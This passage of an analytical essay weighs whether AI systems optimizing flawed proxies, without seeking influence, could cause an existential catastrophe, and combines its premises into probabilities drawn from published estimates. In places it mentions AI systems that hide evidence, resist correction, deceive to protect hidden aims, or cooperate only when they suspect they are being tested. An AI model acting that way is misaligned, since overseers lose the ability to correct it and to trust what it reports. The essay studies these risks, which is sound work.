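| Non-correction | Stands for a time | Stands | Stands for a time |
| Permanence | Falls | Uncertain | Uncertain, and only at lower pressure |
| Severity | Falls, because people recover | Depends on how bad the loss of control is | Depends on what weaker pressure can ruin |

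The gap premise holds in every column because its mathematics does not assume influence-seeking. The pressure premise changes only if strong optimization pressure creates influence-seekers. In that case, developers might have to prevent influence-seeking by optimizing less, which would also reduce the damage from the proxies. If they found another way to prevent it, they could keep the strong pressure, and the last column would become the same as one of the other two.

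The delegation and non-correction premises also have support that doesn't depend on influence-seeking. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people would find it hard to take work back from AI systems. People might have nothing comparably efficient to give the work to, so opting out could be a very hard coordination problem. They might also be unsure how things were going. Both reasons apply even if the systems are obedient. But without influence-seeking, no system would hide evidence to protect itself, and people who decided to act wouldn't also have to overcome resistance from the systems.

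Removing influence-seeking AI systems from the story most weakens the claim that the harm would be permanent, because obedient systems would help with repairs once somebody with authority asked them to. The remaining routes to permanent harm are physical ruin, rules that people deliberately made unchangeable, and firms whose growing profits protect the criteria that made them successful. The DeepMind researcher considered a similar case, in which people had prevented every catastrophe that involved explicit deception, and thought the remaining chance of existential catastrophe from misalignment seemed "pretty low". Wentworth's argument gives a reason to think it might be higher, but he did not explain in that exchange why people could never reverse the selection.

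Experiments could help show how easily a catastrophe could happen without influence-seeking. Researchers could train a series of systems on the same flawed proxy, with more optimization each time, and record when each begins to damage the true goal. At every stage, they could also announce a change to the scorer and watch whether the system tries to prevent it. If serious damage appeared long before any attempt to prevent the change, proxy optimization could do a lot of harm by itself. If the two appeared at about the same level of optimization, most proxy catastrophes would also involve influence-seeking. The researchers would need to disguise some of these tests, because a system that cared about its score might cooperate whenever it suspected that it was being scored on cooperation.

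## How bad the resulting world would be

The severity premise is that if flawed proxies left people permanently unable to steer their society, without any AI system having sought influence, the outcome would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. This premise needs its own argument because permanent loss of control could lead to anything from human extinction to lives better than today's.

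### Four end states

Clarke lists four worlds that Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay could end in:

1. Humans become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly die out, much as insect species do now.
2. People no longer suffer from disease or ageing, but they have no real freedom or understanding of the world. They spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities.
3. Human values are one force among many. The world is better than today's, but people can use only 1% of the cosmic endowment, meaning the resources a civilization could reach by spreading through space.
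4. People corrected the proxies along the way, so the proxies capture much of what people value. Lives are fairly worthwhile, though people still don't use the whole endowment.

Clarke thinks Christiano had something like the third world in mind, but sees no clear reason why it should be the most likely.

Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, does not settle how much potential has to go. Neither does Nick Bostrom's definition of 2002, which the essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes and which covers outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" that potential. Greaves discusses a way to measure the loss. Let E be the expected value of humanity's future before some event and V its expected value afterwards, with immediate, painless extinction counting as zero. The event is an existential catastrophe if

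(E − V)/E > α,

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but also finds 50% reasonable.

Whether the third world counts as a catastrophe depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose first that value is proportional to resources, so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the third world 0.01. If people could previously have expected a future worth 0.2, they have lost 95% of that value, which passes both thresholds. If they could have expected only 0.03, they have lost 67%, which passes only the lower threshold. Someone who was already pessimistic about humanity's prospects therefore has less reason to call the third world a catastrophe.

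Now suppose that value levels off as resources grow, and a thousandth of the endowment is enough for half of all possible value. On one simple curve of this kind, 1% of the endowment gives about 91% of possible value. The third world would then be close to the best possible.

| End state | Catastrophe if value grows in proportion to resources? | Catastrophe if value levels off early? |
|---|---|---|
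| Slow extinction | Yes, unless successors live well | Yes, unless successors live well |
| Addictive virtual lives | Yes, if the lives are poor | Yes, if the lives are poor |
| Some influence, 1% of resources | Probably | Probably not |
| Good lives under corrected proxies | Only if people use a small share of the resources | No |

The exception in the first row comes from Greaves, who argues that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent, sentient beings with good lives take our place. How bad extinction would be also depends on one's view about future people. If each generation had fewer children, humanity could die out without anyone dying early. On a total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, this is an enormous loss. Greaves notes that it is less clear what follows from "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that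 an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone.

How bad the second world would be depends largely on what makes a life go well. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes three accounts. If only pleasant experience counts, the answer depends on how the virtual realities feel, and "unrewarding" suggests they don't feel good. If wellbeing also requires things like knowledge and friendship, the second world has lost most of what matters. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, the second world might even do well, because its inhabitants may have learned to want only the virtual realities.

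Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that few plausible views imply that value levels off early. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, humanity adds so little to the total that each additional galaxy is worth about as much as the last. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, a small amount of suffering can still spoil the result, at least on views that count good and bad things separately.

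They admit that the alternative can seem fanatical. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than guaranteeing a hundred billion people free and happy lives in our solar system. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the view. The third world therefore supports the severity premise only on a disputed view of value, while the first two would be terrible on a much wider range of views.

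### Extinction that nobody intends

If machines damaged something that people need to live, people could die out without any system aiming to kill them. In Critch's production web, this happens when firms use up drinking water and oxygen. People could also die out if they stopped earning enough to buy what they need, as in Kulveit and colleagues' harsher outcome, where AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

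To see how the second route works, suppose a family spends 20% of its income on food. Its income grows by 3% a year, but automated industry competes for farmland and raises the price of food by 10% a year. After about 24 years, the same food costs the family's entire income, even though every buyer of land has only paid the market price for something useful.

Clarke's comparison with insects fits this process in one respect, since a farmer who ploughs a meadow may destroy a species of beetle without knowing it was there. Unlike beetles, people can own land, vote and complain, and hunger is one of the easiest harms to notice. Everyone would starve only if even the last owners and officials lost the authority to order obedient systems to grow food, or could not use it.

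Lost income is therefore more likely to produce a small, rich population and a large, desperate one than to cause extinction. This could still be an existential catastrophe. Greaves counts cases where humanity survives in much smaller numbers at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilization, although a rich elite that kept its technology would not fit that description. Damage to air or water is a more direct route to extinction because it harms the owners too, but that gives them a strong reason to stop it.

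### Measures pushed to the limit

Donald Hobson gives a more general argument that the result would be extinction in a comment on Clarke's post. He thinks that optimizing most easily measured goals hard enough leads to a universe full of "molecular smiley faces", tiny objects that score well but are otherwise worthless. A police system might start with education programmes, then reduce lead pollution, and finally use nanotechnology to rewire people's brains so that they always obey the law. Hobson sees no sharp line between these steps. A system rewarded for accurate weather forecasts might freeze the Earth because that would make the weather easy to predict.

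Unless a measure specifically favours a world with living people in it, some other arrangement of matter will probably score higher. Hobson doesn't expect a mixture of many proxies to help, because people designed each one for the world as it was, and each may reward something absurd once the world changes. For example, a system that learns about the stock market from television might do best by seizing a transmitter and broadcasting good news.

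This argument assumes a great deal of optimization. Suppose ordinary policing cuts a city's crimes from 10,000 a year to 10. Rewiring everyone's brain would prevent the last 10, which adds about a thousandth to the improvement. Only a system that pursues the smallest gains by any available means would take that step for so little. In Neth's example, an optimizer that fully maximizes happiness similarly gives up enormous amounts of beauty for almost no extra happiness. Hobson also assumes nanotechnology and "substantially superhuman" AI, which go far beyond anything in the experiments with reward models.

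Real systems might stop well short of this. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a system can push towards an outcome without searching for every possible way to achieve it. She imagines AI systems that plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but don't build nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains, because nobody designed them to. Customers have some reason to prefer such systems, since an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal too zealously causes trouble for its owner. Grace expects this preference to limit zeal only partly, because some of the harm falls on people other than the owner. She also imagines AI systems that maximize Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. People buy far too many things, but killing them never looks like the best strategy.

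Hobson was less worried about weaker systems that learn by trial and error, which is consistent with his extinction argument if severity rises steeply with capability. But the systems in that argument can easily take all of humanity's resources, and a system that did so to improve its score would be seeking influence well beyond its task. His argument therefore better describes what unlimited optimization would do than what optimizing a proxy would do without influence-seeking.

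### Whether small errors ruin a future

One argument for a milder outcome is that people choose proxies because they track something people want. Companies usually need customers to make a profit, and a police force that reports less crime has often prevented some. Grace makes a similar point about corporations, whose goals clearly differ from humanity's but overlap with them enough that many people are glad corporations exist. Christiano also expected legitimate debate about whether the purposes of AI systems were much worse than those of the shareholders or corrupt officials who might otherwise be in charge.

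Grace adds that human values cover a range. Two people who thought about their values for years would probably still disagree, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. If an AI system's goals fall within that range, a future it shapes should be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other human. Nobody knows how close to that range a system's goals have to come.

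Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future can lose nearly all its worth if the goals shaping it omit even one important part of human value. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might live through one ideal experience over and over. Another might want the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends without caring whether it had done either.

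Grace replies that these cases remove a whole component of value, whereas a system that learns from many examples tends to make smaller mistakes. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators almost never do. She thinks that if AI systems learn values as well as they have learned faces, they might carry out her values better than she does.

Her reply works best for systems that learn from a broad range of human judgements. It is much weaker for measures such as profit or reported crime, because people define these by hand and leave whole features out. A government that maximizes reported life satisfaction could produce something much like Yudkowsky's second example, in which the feeling remains without the thing it was about. Strong optimization also weakens the comparison with faces, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer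 looks for whatever scores highest. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimizing the proxy far enough lowered the score from the larger model that stood in for human judges.

Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap, because it concerns a future shaped entirely by one set of goals. In a world of many firms and agencies, one institution's proxy may cover what another's omits. This helps protect health and income, which many institutions measure, but not human control over society, which hardly any measure.

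In a simple model by Moorhouse and MacAskill, a future's value depends on five independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If these factors are multiplied together, the average future is worth about 0.03, and even a future better than three-quarters of possible futures may be worth only 0.034.

If proxies keep autonomy between 0 and 0.1 and leave the other factors alone, the average value in this model falls to about 0.003. That is a 90% loss, right at Greaves's stricter threshold. If value were instead the average of the five factors, it would fall from 0.5 to 0.41, an 18% loss. Whether this damage to autonomy is roughly an existential catastrophe or a moderate setback therefore depends on whether the other good things in life keep their worth without it. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that some factors multiply, but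 they don't establish that all of them do.

Human control might not produce a good future either. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes a claim that very similar human values can "decorrelate hard" under extreme optimization. For example, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, share many values with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty. If so, losing control to systems that optimize proxies might be a smaller loss than people think.

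But people who keep control can notice a mistake and change course. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Great futures may be just as rare and still be within reach of people who aim for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that societies practised slavery for thousands of years, often without recognizing that it was wrong. If proxies had permanently fixed the direction of such a society, its people could have become richer and healthier without ever ending slavery. Losing the ability to correct such mistakes is the best reason to count even a comfortable version of the third world as a catastrophe, and it applies whether or not anyone would have settled distant galaxies.

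### Police figures and academic papers

CompStat is one of two human institutions Clarke compares in which people pursue measurable goals, with different results. It at first made US cities much safer, but officers later under-recorded crime and targeted people who merely shared the race and age of offenders. If reported crime falls by 80% and real crime by about 40%, as in the New York example, a city that started with 100 crimes, all recorded, would now have about 60 and record only 20, leaving two in three unrecorded. Clarke suspects that CompStat did more harm than good, partly because other successful measures that police introduced at the same time may deserve much of the credit for the safer streets.

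Academics face a similar pressure to "publish or perish" because their careers depend on how many papers they produce. This makes research less valuable in some ways. But much important work continues, and Clarke sees no clearly better system, so the pressure to publish may do more good than harm.

One likely reason for the difference is who controls the evidence. Police officers wrote the records that others used to judge them, and outsiders have little to check when nobody records a crime. Papers are public, so other researchers can ignore a weak one or show that it is wrong. Many researchers also care about their subject and would pursue it even if nobody counted their papers, so the count influences only part of what they do.

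If AI systems ran most institutions on the academic pattern, the result might resemble Clarke's third or fourth world. If they ran them on the police pattern, it would be closer to the second, where the figures are excellent and people cannot tell what they have lost. Neither precedent came close to an existential catastrophe, so they are better evidence about what makes a bad proxy worse than about how bad things could get. Clarke also warns that AI systems may lack the checks and balances and the common sense that restrain human institutions. Academic publishing could move towards the police pattern if AI systems wrote and reviewed the papers and were rewarded for the number published.

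## Combining the premises into a probability

Six premises can each look likely while the conclusion stays unlikely, because all of them have to be true in the same world. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, the chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26%. This multiplication is correct only if each number already takes account of the premises before it:

P(catastrophe) = P(gap) × P(pressure | gap) × P(delegation | gap and pressure) × … × P(severity | the other five)

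The vertical bar means "given that". To assign a probability to the non-correction premise, one has to imagine a world where AI systems already push proxies into the harmful range and make most of the important decisions, and ask whether people there would fix the problem in time. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is better evidence about our world than about that one, because the people who withdrew it could still judge the product for themselves.

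Each probability must also be for the premise coming true without any AI system seeking influence. It may be easier to estimate the six premises assuming that no system ever does, then multiply the result by the probability that this assumption holds.

### Premises that share a cause

Competition affects several premises at once. It gives firms and states a reason to delegate, makes them reluctant to stop, and can weaken the institutions that might repair the damage later. Suppose, for illustration, that competition is equally likely to be fierce or mild.

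| Premise | If competition is fierce | If it is mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Non-correction | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Permanence | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.432 | 0.010 | 0.221 |

The correct answer is 22%, while multiplying the three averages gives about 12%. Multiplying the averages leaves out how the truth of one premise changes the probability of the others. If people have delegated heavily, competition is probably fierce, so the chance of non-correction rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. If people have also failed to correct the problem, the chance of permanence rises from 0.35 to about 0.54. Multiplying 0.7, 0.59 and 0.54 gives about 22%.

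Kulveit and colleagues describe another shared cause, since they expect distortions in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. But a shared cause can also make one premise more likely and another less likely. Damage to air or water could be bad enough to kill everyone, which supports the severity premise, but people would notice it quickly, which counts against the non-correction premise.

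### Two illustrative sets

The two sets of numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a survey or a calculation. Each number is conditional on the premises above it.

| Premise | Lower set | Running product | Higher set | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| Pressure | 0.60 | 0.540 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Delegation | 0.70 | 0.378 | 0.90 | 0.770 |
| Non-correction | 0.30 | 0.113 | 0.60 | 0.462 |
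| Permanence | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.60 | 0.277 |
| Severity | 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.70 | 0.194 |

The lower set gives about 1.1% and the higher set about 19%, roughly seventeen times as much. Non-correction is twice as likely in the higher set and permanence three times as likely, so together they account for a factor of six. The other four premises combined account for a factor of about 2.9. Using the higher set's values for only non-correction and permanence would raise the lower estimate from 1.1% to 6.8%. The opposite change would cut the higher estimate from 19% to 3.2%.

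Someone could hold the lower set of estimates because they expect obedient AI systems to help with repairs once anyone in authority asks. Someone who expects the people in authority to lose the ability to work out what to ask for, or expects some physical damage to become irreversible before they ask, could hold the higher set. Better experiments on reward models would do little to settle this disagreement, because they would mostly provide evidence about the pressure premise.

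If both people's numbers assume a world without influence-seeking AI, they still have to multiply their results by the probability of such a world. If that probability is one half, the result falls to about 10% for the higher set of numbers and about 0.6% for the lower set.

### The error of too many steps

Splitting an argument into steps can also make its conclusion look less likely than it is. Suppose someone believes a claim with 60% confidence, and a critic splits it into three steps. To keep the same confidence, the person would need to give each step about 84% on average. Many people hesitate to go that high on an uncertain matter. If they give each step 70% instead, the product is 34%, although they have learned nothing new about the claim.

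Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses it in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), where he gives a six-premise argument about AI systems that do seek power. He assigned the premises 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5% by 2070. He then rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as a series of ways that things could go well.

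Agreement between the versions is only modestly reassuring, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the combined probability ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also warns that merging premises into one broad question can hide how many things have to go wrong.

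The same check works on the proxy story. Non-correction and permanence together amount to the claim that, given heavy delegation and harmful proxies, people would never repair the drift. The lower set of numbers implies a 6% chance of this, and the higher set 36%. Someone who would have said 20% if asked for this probability directly should reconsider the separate numbers, the direct answer, or both.

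Carlsmith's more general doubt was that his argument described "a very specific way things could go". Jedlička similarly considers the probability of gradual scenarios limited because they leave out resistance. That is a good reason to doubt the exact sequence in any one story, but the six premises cover many sequences, and the probability of non-correction should already account for resistance. Lowering that probability because people would resist, and then discounting the total for the same reason, would count the objection twice.

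### What researchers have estimated

People in the field often use "p(doom)" to mean a personal guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. Estimates of the separate steps are even scarcer than estimates of the total. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the total into four component probabilities, but its authors knew of no expert estimates of them and used illustrative values.

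The closest thing to an estimate for the proxy-optimization scenario comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), which contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. One scenario was Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay, in which AI systems pursue easy-to-measure goals, "causing us to permanently lose some influence over the future". The wording excluded catastrophes that also involved a hostile superintelligence or the influence-seekers of Part II.

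The median answers for the five scenarios all lay between 10% and 12.5%, and the means between 15% and 18%. The "other" category had a median of 20%. These probabilities assume that a catastrophe has already happened, so they don't measure how likely one is. Someone who thought AI had a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that Part I had a 12% chance of being the cause if one happened, would put the overall probability of the proxy scenario at 2.4%.

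The respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while nearly all respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Their median self-reported confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The definitions were also loose. Losing "some influence" is much milder than losing the ability to steer society, and a catastrophe "due to AI" technically included a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. One respondent recalled being unsure whether to count such cases. One of the survey's authors recommended treating the results only as signposts.

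Christiano gave a broader estimate on Filan's AXRP podcast in 2021, saying that a failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This expected loss is the probability of failure multiplied by the average share of the future's value that failure would destroy. An expected loss of 15% could therefore mean a 15% chance of losing everything or a 50% chance of losing 30%. Christiano also said that the worst possible alignment failure would destroy close to 100% of that value. His estimate covers every kind of misalignment, and he did not say how much of it came from systems that merely pursue bad proxies.

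A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper also reports that the audience at a Harvard discussion of existential risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the event began. These people had chosen to attend, so the gap shows how much an average depends on who answers. Neither group gave separate estimates for proxy optimization and takeovers, or for accidents and deliberate misuse.

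David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a much higher figure in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. He put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, meaning a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed. The interviewer had asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave only the total. He said his estimate would be only 5% or 10% if he counted a future full of flourishing, competitive successors to humanity as good. His estimate therefore changes about tenfold depending on how he judges that future, even though he expects the same events.

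Other recent assessments of gradual disempowerment don't give numerical probabilities. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* calls it the baseline scenario "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first" and considers humans unlikely to survive long afterward. 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain in its profile of the problem.

| Source | Estimate | Does it isolate the non-adversarial case? |
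|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, survey of 2020 | Median of 10% to 12.5% of AI existential catastrophes | Nearly, but with loose definitions |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | About 5%, later over 10%, by 2070 | No, it covers only power-seeking AI |
| Christiano, 2021 | Future 10% to 20% worse in expectation | No, it covers all misalignment |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | No, it covers every route |
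| Duvenaud, 2025 | 70% to 80% by 2100 | No, he gave no breakdown |

Even the survey's Part I category may include systems that deceive people to protect a hidden aim, as long as they fit neither of the excluded scenarios. The category's share is somewhat larger than the 5% implied by the DeepMind researcher's odds of 20 to 1, but the researcher considered only misalignment, while the survey also covered war and misuse. Nobody has published an estimate that works through the six premises assuming that no AI system seeks influence.

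### Proxies as a risk factor

Proxy optimization could also make some other catastrophe more likely. A health ministry whose AI systems have learned to report good figures might miss the first signs of an engineered epidemic. Officials who can no longer check their intelligence reports might start a war over a false one. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk works in much the same way.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely course is a mixed one, in which people gradually lose some of their influence and then a coup or a misaligned AI quickly takes the rest. He gave the example of someone announcing on the radio that they are the new president. Today the plotters have to persuade many soldiers, and an official can phone those soldiers to check the claim, but with an automated army there might be nobody to phone.

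We can count this contribution separately. Let d be the chance that uncorrected drift weakens institutions without itself causing an existential catastrophe. Let q be the chance of an existential catastrophe from war, misuse or hostile AI if institutions stay sound, and r the chance if they have weakened. Drift then adds

d × (r − q)

to the total risk. In the lower illustrative set, the first four premises are all true with a probability of 11.3%. Subtracting the 1.1% in which proxies alone cause the catastrophe leaves d at about 10.2%. If weak institutions raise the other risks by 10 percentage points, drift adds about 1 percentage point, nearly as much as the direct risk. In the higher set, d is about 26.8% and drift adds 2.7 points, far less than the direct 19%. Someone who doubts that proxies could do permanent damage by themselves therefore has reason to give relatively more attention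 to what they might do to institutions.

This calculation counts only the increase in the other risks. If institutions would have failed to prevent a particular war anyway, that war adds nothing to the contribution from proxies. Christiano similarly told Filan that one could call nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution, but that this way of counting would also make almost every later disaster an AI risk.

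The increase could be negative. Duvenaud thinks AI advice might help people see dangers and coordinate against them while competition makes their situation worse, and he does not know which effect would be larger. A defence ministry, for example, might avoid accidental war more reliably even as it serves its citizens less well. An estimate of the indirect risk therefore needs evidence about how particular institutions handle emergencies, such as whether a health agency with excellent official figures still detects an outbreak in an unannounced drill.
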